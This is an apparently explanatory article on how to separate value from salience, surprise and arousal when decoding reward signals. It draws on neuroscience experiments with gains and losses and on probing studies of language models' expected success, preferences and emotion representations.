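# Separating value from salience, surprise and other confounds when decoding reward signals in neural networks

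## Value, salience, surprise and what a reward probe reads

A reward signal is a quantity inside a brain or artificial neural network that changes with how good an outcome is, or how good an outcome the system can expect. Neuroscientists have looked for such signals for decades, recording from brain cells or scanning whole brains while animals and people work for juice, food or money. More recently, machine-learning researchers have looked for them inside large language models, usually with a probe, which is a small statistical model that predicts a reward-related quantity from the numbers the language model computes as it processes text.

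In both fields, a signal that rises with reward may track value or any of several things that vary with it. A good outcome also matters more than an indifferent one, is often less expected, and usually calls for a particular action. Researchers in neuroeconomics, the field that studies how brains value options and choose between them, have designed experiments to separate these factors. Some of these experiments carry over to language models almost unchanged, and others have no obvious counterpart.

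### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector, often several thousand numbers long, called the hidden state or, in many papers, "activations". At the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes. Anything the model has computed about the text so far and will use to predict the next token must be encoded in these vectors.

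To fit a probe, a researcher collects texts and gives each one a label y, for instance 1 if the model went on to answer correctly and 0 if it did not. The researcher then runs the model on the texts and stores the hidden state h from one layer and one token position. A linear probe predicts the label as w·h + b, where w holds one weight for each number in h and b is a constant. The researcher fits the probe by finding the weights that bring its predictions closest to the labels.

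Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fit their probes in a typical way in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They minimised squared error for continuous labels and used logistic regression, which converts w·h + b into a probability, for yes-or-no labels. They also penalised large weights, because a vector with thousands of entries can match a modest number of labels by chance. They chose the layer, token and penalty strength by cross-validation, fitting on four fifths of the data, scoring on the remaining fifth, and rotating which fifth was held out.

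Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used a two-layer probe instead of a linear one. The first layer computes many weighted sums of the hidden state and sets the negative ones to zero, and the second takes a weighted sum of the results. Such a probe can detect nonlinear relations that a linear probe misses, which matters for telling value from salience.

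The standard score for yes-or-no labels is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the order is reversed, and a value of 0 means the classifier separates the classes perfectly but with the wrong sign (*Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, 2026).

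AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. We therefore can't infer from a high AUROC whether the scores are accurate as probabilities or which score corresponds to "neutral". For continuous labels, papers usually report a correlation between predicted and true labels.

### What successful decoding leaves open

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) describes an early reward probe that illustrates the problem on a small scale. The researchers trained small models to continue film reviews and rewarded them for positive language. To calculate the reward, they used a dictionary in which human annotators had rated words from −4 to +4. They added up the ratings, divided the sum by five, and limited the result to between −10 and +10. They then trained a probe to estimate this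 feedback from the models' activations, using contrasts such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful".

A word with a rating of +3 adds 0.6 to the reward. One model might represent an estimate of the reward the word earns, and another might represent only how pleasant the word is. A probe would do equally well on both, because in this set-up the reward is always one fifth of the rating. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Distinguishing the two models would require texts in which a pleasant word lowers the reward or an unpleasant one raises it.

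Probes for properties other than reward can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that labels each word's grammatical category with high accuracy, although the model may encode only which word it is. Most words belong mainly to one category, so the probe can infer the category from the word's identity.

A second gap comes from the probe itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises work that established that probe accuracy depends on both what the hidden state contains and what the probe can learn, and that a flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from the input. One remedy is to train the same probe on randomised labels and measure its accuracy. Another is a text-only baseline, which predicts the original labels from surface features of the text without using hidden states. Lugoloobi and colleagues used two such baselines,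 one based on question length and the other a linear model on the question's word frequencies. A linear probe's failure to find a property is also hard to interpret, because the property may still be present at another layer, at another token, or in a form no linear probe can recover.

The third gap is between information being present in a hidden state and the model using it. A hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its review of interpretability methods. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping those vectors no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the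 answer, though a probe recovered little about the count. Evidence that a model uses information has to come from interventions like these swaps. For language models, the common interventions are steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states during a run, and ablation, which sets chosen activations to zero or removes a direction.

### Value and what travels with it

Value is how good or bad an outcome or situation is for the agent, on a signed scale with neutral at zero. Salience is how important or attention-grabbing an event is, whether it is good or bad. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with the odours of a predator and of ripe fruit, which are both highly salient to an animal but have opposite values.

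A common way to measure salience is by how far the value lies from neutral. In *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017) had people in a brain scanner rate cues from 1 to 9 for pleasantness. They used the rating as the value and its squared distance from the midpoint, 5, as the salience. Cues rated 1 or 9 both have a salience of 16, and a cue rated 5 has a salience of 0.

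Many older results are ambiguous because value and salience were too closely correlated in the experiments. If an experiment uses only neutral and pleasant cues, rated 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, their saliences are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the correlation between value and salience is 0.96. Hardly any analysis could separate them. With one cue at each rating from 1 to 9, the correlation drops to exactly zero, which is why some experiments combine gains with losses.

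If the hidden state encodes a signed value v, a two-layer probe can compute the distance from neutral, which is the absolute value of v. One unit passes v when it is positive, another passes −v when v is negative, and the probe adds the two. A two-layer probe may therefore predict salience well even when the model represents only value. A linear probe can't compute the absolute value of v from v, which is a reason to prefer it when testing whether a signal is signed.

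Arousal is a subject's general state of activation in response to strong events, whether positive or negative. Salience is a property of the event, but the two go together. According to Zhang and colleagues, a more salient option brings more attention, more emotional arousal and stronger preparation to move.

The terms valence and sentiment apply mostly to language. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant character of a word, a text or a state, and sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, whatever the text implies for anyone's goals. "I regret to inform you that your opponent has withdrawn" has a gloomy tone but is good news for the reader. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, distinguishes judging that a friend is upset from being upset. An actor, for example, can follow a character's pain without feeling any. This distinction is easy to miss in a language model, where a hidden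 state that separates happy passages from sad ones could reflect a judgement about a character in the text.

### Surprise and reward prediction error

Surprise measures how improbable an event was. In bits, a token's surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise and a token with probability 1/64 has 6. Surprise doesn't depend on whether the event is good or bad, so a disaster and an equally improbable windfall have the same surprise.

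The signed counterpart is the reward prediction error, and it needs a formula for value first. Write s for the present state and r for the reward still to come. The value of the state is the reward one should expect from it:

V(s) = E[r | s]

The prediction error at step t compares what has just arrived, plus what now lies ahead, with what the agent expected a moment earlier:

dₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

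The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Papers number the time steps differently, but the definitions are equivalent. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, subtract the present value from the next one, while *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* subtracts the previous value from the present one, as here.

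Suppose a thirsty animal sees either a green or a red light, with equal probability. Juice follows the green light with probability 0.8 and the red light with probability 0.2. Juice counts as 1, no juice as 0, and γ is 1. The value is 0.5 before either light comes on, and 0 after the trial ends because no more juice will come.

| Event | Value before | Reward | Value after | Prediction error | Surprise (bits) |
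|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light comes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 1.00 |
| Red light comes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.00 |
| Juice after green | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.32 |
| No juice after green | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 2.32 |

The two lights are equally surprising but have opposite prediction errors. Value and prediction error also differ. Just before the juice arrives, the animal's expectation is high, at 0.8, but the juice adds an error of only 0.2 because the light had already predicted most of its value. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain follow the error column closely. As Bech and colleagues recount, after training these cells fire at the cue that predicts reward. They respond less, or in some monkey experiments not at all, to a reward the animal fully expects, and they drop below their resting rate when an expected reward fails to come.

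The same arithmetic applies to a language model halfway through a mathematics problem. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If 5 of 10 sampled continuations of the partial solution end correctly, its estimated value is 0.5. If the model then writes another paragraph and 8 of 10 continuations from there end correctly, the prediction error for that paragraph is +0.3.

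### O'Doherty's rival explanations

*The problem with value* (O'Doherty, 2014) reviews the processes that can be mistaken for a value signal in the brain. For example, a neuron might fire more for a light that predicts juice than for a light that predicts nothing. The neuron may encode the value of the juice, but other processes could also explain the difference.

A cell that seems to encode value may instead encode the identity of the outcome. If it stands for juice, it would fire just as much after the animal had drunk its fill and no longer wanted any. The cell may also encode information, since a light that settles what will happen next is informative whether the outcome is good or bad. O'Doherty also lists the bodily and motor consequences of expecting a reward. The animal's heart speeds up (an autonomic response) and its tongue prepares to lick (a skeletomotor one), and a cell involved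 in either would look like a value cell to anyone who recorded nothing else. The last two alternatives on the list are salience and attention, which earlier papers had already described.

A burst of firing at an unexpected reward could reflect a positive prediction error, but according to *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events*, it could equally reflect the attention, arousal or motivation that any striking event triggers.

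Language models have no bodies, so the bodily items on the list don't apply to them. The rest have fairly direct counterparts. A task's topic can be mistaken for its value, as juice can, and the nearest thing to a motor plan is the token the model is about to produce. "Attention" has a different meaning in the transformer, the standard design for language models, where it names the mechanism by which one token's vector draws on the vectors of others. It does not mean that something has become important to the model. O'Doherty also saw a use for the non-value signals, because they can reveal which computations a brain region contributes to a decision.

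### Five quantities that papers call reward or value

Neuroscientists usually use "value" to mean how good an outcome is for the animal. Papers on language models use "value" and "reward" for at least five different quantities.

Expected success is the probability that the model, continuing from its current text, will reach a correct answer. This is what Xu and colleagues mean by value, and the "value neurons" they report are the entries of the hidden state that best predict it. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimate it with rollouts, which are sampled continuations that a program marks right or wrong. They drew 50 per question for their smaller models and 5 for the larger GPT-OSS-20B. With 5 rollouts the label can take only six values, and for a question the model gets right half the time its standard error is about 0.22, against 0.07 with 50. A probe may therefore seem poor partly because its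 labels are noisy. Expected success runs from 0 to 1, with no neutral point like the 5 in Zhang and colleagues' work, and a wrong answer brings no penalty beyond the missing reward.

Change in expected success is how much the probability of success rises or falls from one step of a solution to the next. It is the language-model version of prediction error. Xu and colleagues measured it at paragraph breaks and named the entries that predict it "dopamine neurons".

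A reward model is a separate network that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and assigns each reply a score. Developers build one from a language model by replacing the matrix that scores the next token with one that outputs a single number, as *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes. Training pushes the preferred reply's score above the rejected one's. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.5 points means a probability of about 0.92 that people prefer the higher-scoring reply. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying these networks, makes explicit that the score is a linear function of the final hidden state after a rescaling step. A linear probe on a reward model's own last layer should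 therefore succeed more or less by construction, so finding the score there is much less informative than finding it in the hidden states of a different model.

Revealed preference measures how much a model favours an option, as inferred from its choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two tasks to complete, drawing the tasks from a pool of 6,000, and fitted a utility to each task that best explained the choices. A linear probe on the hidden states of Gemma-3-27B predicted the utilities of unseen tasks with a correlation of about 0.87. They were looking for what they call an evaluative representation, which might represent an ice cream as good, rather than a descriptive one, which might represent it as cold. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead had models say which of two past conversations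 had made them happier. This measures what models report, which can differ from what they choose. According to Williams, their probes on twelve open models predicted the answers 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for utilities fitted to the answers.

A good–bad axis is a direction in hidden-state space with favourable situations at one end and unfavourable ones at the other. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) extracted one from models that they had rewarded and punished in a maze. They interpret a position on this axis as the model's running estimate of how well things are going relative to what it is trying to achieve. Of the five quantities, this one is closest to the neuroscientist's signed value. Williams's objection also applies to it most strongly, because a preference, a judgement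 about what is good or a role the model is playing could each produce such an axis.

One request can carry all five labels. The figures below are invented, for a model that has to add forty three-digit numbers.

| Quantity | Example label | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 0.90: 45 of 50 continuations are correct | Certain failure |
| Change in expected success | −0.40, after a slip in carrying | The last step changed nothing |
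| Reward-model score | 1.7 for the finished reply | Nothing by itself; only differences count |
| Revealed preference | −0.8: the model usually picks the other task | Depends on how the researcher fixes the scale |
| Good–bad axis | +1: the run ended in a rewarded outcome | Neither good nor bad |

This model is likely to succeed at a task it would rather not do. A probe that outputs 0.90 here could measure expected success very well without measuring preference at all, and calling it a "value probe" would hide the difference. Someone who claims to read expected success has to rule out the difficulty and length of the question. For a preference, the first confound to check is the task's topic, and for a reward-model score it may be a cheerful tone. Testing a reward probe therefore begins with naming the quantity it is meant to read, because that quantity determines which confounds the experiment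 has to remove.

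## Using gains and losses to separate value from salience

An experiment can separate value from salience if it includes outcomes on both sides of neutral, as the ratings from 1 to 9 showed. Gains and losses of 1, 2 and 3 points are another example. Value and salience have a correlation of 1 across the gains alone and −1 across the losses alone. Across all six outcomes the correlation is 0, because every gain has a loss of the same size.

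The table shows how three kinds of signal would respond to the six outcomes.

| Signal | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Salience | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gains only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A researcher who uses only gains sees only the three right-hand columns, where the rows are identical. The rows differ once losses are included. As losses grow, the value signal keeps falling, the salience signal rises again to form a U, and the gains-only signal stays flat.

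The gains-only signal equals half the value plus half the salience. At +2 it is (2 + 2)/2 = 2, and at −2 it is (−2 + 2)/2 = 0. A regression that includes both value and salience will therefore give them equal weight, and a researcher may easily conclude that the signal encodes both when it just does not respond to losses.

Gains and losses have to balance to separate value from salience. With outcomes of −1, +1, +2 and +3, which include only one small loss, value and salience still correlate at 0.87.

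The same reasoning gives a quick test for a reward probe, which is to train it on gains alone and then use it to rank a loss of 1 point against a loss of 3. Without noise, a probe that reads value always scores the smaller loss higher, for an AUROC of 1. A probe that reads salience scores the larger loss higher, for an AUROC of 0, and one that reads a gains-only signal scores both losses the same, for an AUROC of 0.5.

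### Foods, money and shocks

Litt, Plassmann and colleagues (2011), in *Dissociating Valuation and Saliency Signals during Decision-Making*, applied the design to food. They recruited 20 people who had not eaten much beforehand and showed them pictures of 60 foods while scanning their brains. Half were foods most people like, such as potato chips and candy bars, and half were foods most people dislike, such as liverwurst and baby food. Participants had two seconds per picture to answer "Strong No", "No", "Yes" or "Strong Yes" to eating the food after the experiment. The answers were binding because the researchers drew one trial at random and carried out the participant's decision.

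The researchers scored each of the four answers for value and salience. Value ran from −2 for "Strong No" to +2 for "Strong Yes", with no zero, and salience was 2 for either strong answer and 1 for either weak one. They entered both measures into one regression for each point in the brain. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes), the rostral anterior cingulate and the posterior cingulate rose with value but not with salience. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, the posterior insula and several areas involved in movement and vision rose with salience but not with value, forming the expected U when plotted against value. Only the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine signal, and the cuneus, a visual area, tracked both.

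People also answered faster when they felt strongly, which supports the salience measure independently of the scans. But they answered "yes" faster than "no", so responses to liked and disliked foods were not fully symmetric. Litt and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed strong likes and strong dislikes involve equal attention, arousal and preparation to move, and that their experiment can't tell those three apart. They also didn't correct their statistical threshold for the many points they tested, so the longer lists of regions are less reliable than the main contrast.

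Zhang and colleagues used a wider range of outcomes. Their 18 participants could win money, lose money, see a pleasant face or receive an electric shock, each at four levels. For example, the winnings were $1, $5, $20 or $100. A shape on the screen showed which kind of outcome might come, and the filled part of the shape showed how strong it would be. Participants rated these cues but made no choices, which kept signals related to choosing out of the data.

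Using squared distance from the middle rating as salience, the researchers again found value in the orbitofrontal cortex, a U-shaped response in the anterior insula, and both in the ventral striatum. The results differed in the rostral anterior cingulate, which tracked value in the food experiment but salience in this one. The two groups' peaks were more than a centimetre apart, so they may be in different areas that share a name. Zhang and colleagues' cues also confounded outcome strength with visual salience, because fuller shapes promised stronger outcomes and were more conspicuous. They therefore estimated visual salience separately and traced it mostly to sensory areas.

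Neither analysis of average activity shows whether gains and losses share a single scale. *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain* (2014) addresses this with patterns of activity across many neighbouring points, recorded while people predicted pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the pattern that coded the value of pleasant outcomes resembled the one for unpleasant outcomes, as expected of a signed value signal. A probe trained on gains and tested on losses would measure something similar. In the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, the upper part encoded value and the lower part encoded salience.

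### Single neurons and the parietal dispute

Scanners average over large numbers of cells, so a region that follows both value and salience may contain two separate populations. Recordings from single neurons can show whether it does. Bissonette and colleagues review an experiment by Roesch and Olson (2004), in which monkeys had to remember a location and then look towards it. Two cues at the start of each trial signalled the reward for success (one or three drops of juice) and the penalty for failure (a time-out of one or eight seconds). The researchers compared three combinations: large reward and small penalty, small reward and small penalty, and small reward and large penalty.

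The monkeys' behaviour confirmed that the design separated value from motivation. When given a choice, they preferred large rewards and avoided large penalties, so the conditions differed in value. They also made fewer errors and responded faster than in the neutral condition when either the reward or the penalty was large, so both raised their motivation. Across 176 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, average firing was highest for the large reward and lowest for the large penalty. Across 135 neurons in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, average firing rose for both.

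Bissonette's own group ran a similar experiment with rats, in which an odour signalled a large reward, a small reward, or a small reward with a risk of bitter quinine after an error. In the ventral striatum, some neurons fired most for the large reward and least for the quinine risk, while others fired more for either of these than for the small reward alone. The region that carried both value and salience signals in the human scans therefore seems to contain two kinds of cell, at least in rats. A hidden state could likewise contain one direction for value and another for salience, and a probe trained only on gains could learn either direction or a blend of the two.

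The evidence from the parietal cortex is more disputed. Many earlier experiments had found that neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps direct the eyes, fire more when a larger reward is offered. Leathers and Olson (2012) added penalties and reported that LIP neurons responded strongly to cues for both large rewards and large penalties, as they would if they encoded salience. In the dispute that followed, which Bissonette and colleagues also cover, Newsome and colleagues objected that the conclusion rested on a brief period early in each trial, and that the recordings lacked features that other laboratories regularly find in LIP. Leathers and Olson defended their result in a reply.

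The human data show a split between upper and lower parietal cortex, so the two sides could both be right if they recorded from different places. *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice* also cites growing evidence that LIP has subdivisions with different roles. Similarly, two laboratories that probe the same model at different layers or token positions may disagree about value and salience without either having made a mistake.

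### Measuring salience instead of assuming it

All these designs assume that a punishment is salient. Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka (2022), in *Salience memories formed by value, novelty and aversiveness jointly shape object responses*, tested that assumption with two monkeys. They taught the animals to associate abstract pictures with a reward, with nothing, or with one of three punishments: a puff of air, salty water or a time-out. To measure value, they had the monkeys choose between two pictures and receive the outcome. To measure salience, they let the monkeys look freely at four pictures with nothing at stake and recorded which one they looked at first.

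| Punishment | Chose the neutral picture over the punished one | First looks, compared with the neutral picture |
|---|---|---|
| Air puff, monkey B | 98% | Clearly more |
| Air puff, monkey R | 68% | Slightly more, not significant |
| Salty water, both monkeys | 88% | About the same |
| Time-out, both monkeys | 78% | About the same |

The monkeys disliked all three punishments, but only the air puff drew their gaze, and clearly so only in monkey B. The evidence here that punishment can raise salience therefore comes from one animal, though both show that it doesn't have to. Neurons in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and the substantia nigra reticulata, two areas that help control gaze, tracked the monkeys' gaze rather than their choices. In monkey B, they responded to the air-puff pictures much as they did to rewarded ones, and to the salty-water and time-out pictures about as they did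 to neutral ones.

An experimenter who had used only salty water as the loss could easily have mistaken salience for value. Suppose a pure salience signal responds with 2 to a rewarded picture and 0 to both the neutral and the salty ones. If the experimenter codes the three values as +1, 0 and −1, the signal correlates with value at 0.87. The design included a loss, but the loss wasn't salient, so it didn't help separate value from salience.

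Motivation and attention are both part of what people call salience, but the same punishment can raise one without the other. In Roesch and Olson's task, the threat of a long time-out made monkeys work harder. In a free-viewing experiment, however, monkeys looked no more often at a picture that had led to time-outs. The monkeys could avoid the time-out by performing well in the first experiment, but had nothing to gain or avoid in the second.

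In *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022) separated attention from salience. They trained two monkeys to watch one of two pictures for a change in brightness. Each picture also stood for an amount of juice. The monkeys attended to the picture that the task required, but neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded mainly to the picture that stood for more juice, whether or not the animal was attending to it.

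### Building gains and losses for a language model

Many probes of expected success label a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, but these labels can't separate value from salience. If 0 counts as neutral, salience equals value. If neutral lies halfway between the two, or a wrong answer loses a point, both outcomes are equally far from neutral, so salience never varies. Rollouts give finer labels, such as 0.3 or 0.8, but these still run from no gain to a full gain, and their distance from 0.5 measures how certain the result is, not salience. Separating value from salience requires at least two sizes of gain and two sizes of loss.

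The simplest way to add losses is to state them in the prompt. Scientific American describes an experiment in which nine language models played for points and were told that some options came with pain or pleasure. The researchers borrowed the idea from research on animals, which face similar trade-offs between food and pain.

Roesch and Olson's combination of reward and penalty can also be set up in a prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 or 3 points and a wrong one loses 1 or 3. If the model succeeds with probability p, its expected score is p × reward − (1 − p) × penalty. The amount at stake is the gap between the best and the worst result.

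| Reward if right | Penalty if wrong | At stake | Expected points, 50% success | Expected points, 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | +1 | +2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | +2.4 |

The first three rows correspond to the monkeys' three conditions. The fourth adds a case the monkeys did not face, with high stakes but a neutral expected value. When the model succeeds half the time, the correlation between expected points and stakes is 0. When it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the correlation rises to 0.62 and every row becomes a gain. The researcher therefore has to choose questions that the model gets right about half the time, because with a strong model and an easy benchmark, the design fails without any visible sign.

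The wording of prompts can also introduce confounds. If every gain prompt contains "earn" and every loss prompt contains "lose", a probe can distinguish them by the verb alone. A safer prompt defines arbitrary symbols at the start, such as a square worth +3 and a circle worth −3, and swaps their meanings in half of the prompts, much as Litt and colleagues varied which button meant "yes". Larger outcomes also tend to come with larger numerals, just as stronger outcomes came with fuller shapes in the money-and-shock experiment. Stating some amounts in points and others in hundredths of a point removes this correlation, because "300 hundredths" and "3 points" are worth the same.

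Telling a model in a prompt that points matter doesn't guarantee that it values them. Before interpreting a probe, a researcher should check that the model picks the option with more points when given a choice, as the monkeys did with juice.

During training, outcomes have consequences for the model because rewards change its weights. The maze that Han, Chalmers and Izmailov used had one size of reward and one size of punishment, apart from a small penalty per step, so a graded version would need several kinds of tile, with values from, say, −3 to +3. Many training methods subtract the average reward before they update the model. If the average is +2, an outcome of +1 discourages the behaviour that led to it. The neutral point is then the model's average reward, which changes during training.

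### Finding the neutral point

Measuring salience as distance from neutral depends on getting the neutral point right. Suppose that, for the same six outcomes from −3 to +3, the agent's real neutral point is −1, perhaps because it expected to lose a point. The distances from neutral are then 2, 1, 0, 2, 3 and 4, and their correlation with value is 0.72 instead of 0.

With squared distances, the effect of a wrong neutral point can be worked out exactly. Write v for the rating, m for the true neutral point and n for the one that the researcher assumes. Then

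(v − m)² = (v − n)² + 2(n − m)v + constant

Suppose a signal follows salience alone, with a true neutral point of 4, and the researcher assumes 5. The middle term becomes 2v, so a regression on value and assumed salience gives value a false positive weight. If the true neutral point is above the assumed one, the false weight is negative. The weight on salience stays correct either way. A U-shaped response is therefore stronger evidence of salience than a slope is of value, and a small value effect alongside a strong U-shaped response may come from a misplaced neutral point.

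Human surveys show that the neutral point can be far from the middle of a scale. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) collects estimates of the point on a 0–10 wellbeing scale at which life is neither good nor bad for a person. The average is 2.82, and people place the point higher when asked about neutrality than when asked whether life is worth living. A whole life is different from a cue in an experiment, but in both cases the middle of the scale need not be neutral.

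For language models, preferences alone can't locate a neutral point. *AI Wellbeing*, the 2026 study from the Center for AI Safety, gives each experience a mean utility μ and a spread σ, according to Williams. In a model of this kind, the probability of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference into a probability. As with reward-model scores, only differences matter, so the formula can't show which experiences lie above zero.

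The usual way to find a zero point is to compare having something with having nothing. If a model prefers A and B together to A alone, B must be worth more than zero. Williams reports that the study had models compare bundles of options, and that the answers suggested a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful as well as its order. The researchers also fixed an absolute zero, which let them call some experiences good and others bad. *AI Wellbeing* lists 18 kinds of interaction on the resulting scale, from +2.30 for positive personal reflection to −1.63 for a jailbreak attempt, in which a user tries to get the model to break its safety rules. Coding scores +0.70, writing bad news −0.12 and tedious tasks −0.33.

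These 18 scores happen to make a good set of stimuli because their correlation with their distances from zero is only 0.11. This correlation depends heavily on where zero is. If the true zero were 0.4 lower, five of the ten negative categories would become positive and the correlation would rise to 0.59.

Other measurements only partly support the zero point. The researchers also asked models to rate from 1 to 7 how happy an experience had made them, with 4 as neither happy nor unhappy. Williams reports that these ratings correlated with the preference-based utilities at 0.47 on average across 42 models, so an interaction that is neutral by one measure may well not be neutral by the other.

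The study also let models end a conversation, and they were more likely to do so when the conversation had low utility. In principle, this behaviour gives a neutral point, the utility at which a model is indifferent between continuing and stopping. But the link between utility and stopping was much weaker in some models than in others, and Williams points out that a model may end a conversation because it judges the request inappropriate. Models also had no matching way to ask for more of a good conversation, so the behavioural evidence covers only the negative side.

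Given this uncertainty, a researcher should repeat the analysis with several plausible neutral points and report whether the conclusion changes. The Happier Lives Institute recommends the same practice to people who estimate the benefits of charity.

### What could stand in for arousal

Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka could measure salience by watching the monkeys' eyes. Language models offer several substitutes, all of them imperfect.

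Human ratings of arousal are the easiest to obtain, since published lexicons rate thousands of words for how calming or exciting people find them. They are useful for matching gain and loss texts on tone, but they measure readers' reactions to the words rather than the salience of the outcome for the model. For example, "You lose 300 points" contains no exciting words, while a poem about a storm may contain many even though nothing is at stake for the model.

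Like salience, the norm (length) of the hidden state vector is never negative. But it also varies for reasons unrelated to importance, such as the layer and the token's position. Comparing norms therefore makes sense only at the same layer and position, across prompts that differ only in the outcome. Even then, a larger norm for both gains and losses would not be enough to infer arousal without behavioural evidence.

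Attention from later tokens to the outcome token seems closer to gaze. However, many transformers direct a large share of attention to the first token regardless of its content, and a model may attend to a token for grammatical reasons. Attention also may not track reward salience. The two diverged even in the monkeys, where both terms had their ordinary meaning: the animals attended to one picture while their orbitofrontal neurons responded to another.

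A behavioural test would match free viewing more closely. After a model has learned what several symbols are worth, the researcher could show it four of them, tell it that no points are available, and let it ask about one. If it asks about the +3 and −3 symbols more often than about the +1 and −1 symbols, large outcomes of both signs are salient to it. If it asks only about the gains, the losses are like the salty water, and the experiment needs different losses.

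### Valence and arousal inside language models

Work on emotions offers the most direct evidence so far that models represent the sign of an event separately from its intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic collected stories about 171 emotions. They averaged Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states for each emotion, then subtracted the average for the other emotions to get one vector per emotion. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first component correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

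van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis on two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each of these models wrote nine stories per emotion, without naming the emotion, and the researchers ran both sets of stories through both models. To remove general features of language, they also projected out the main directions of variation among 40 neutral stories.

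| Model and stories | Best correlation with valence | Best correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (original study) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Apertus-8B, Apertus stories | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B, Gemma stories | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Apertus stories | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma stories | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence replicated well, but arousal replicated poorly. A correlation of 0.83 accounts for 69 per cent of the variance in the ratings, one of 0.45 for 20 per cent, and one of 0.17 for only 3 per cent. The arousal result improved in both models with Gemma's stories, so the stories probably explain much of the weakness. They may not have varied enough in intensity. It is too early to conclude that small models represent valence without arousal.

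The strength of the valence axis also depended on the layer. In Apertus the axis appeared only in the second half of the network, while in Gemma it was strongest in the first half and faded in later layers. A researcher who probed both models at the same relative depth might find valence in one and miss it in the other.

Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so finding valence on the first and arousal on the second doesn't prove that the model represents them separately. The first component also isn't always valence. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, applied a similar method to nine emotions in several kinds of network. In the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first component separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUROC of 0.77. In a network trained on electrical recordings of the brain, joy and fear were at the same end of the first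 component, which scored 0.51 on valence, close to chance. That component tracked something like arousal, and Radwan had to use valence labels to get a valence axis.

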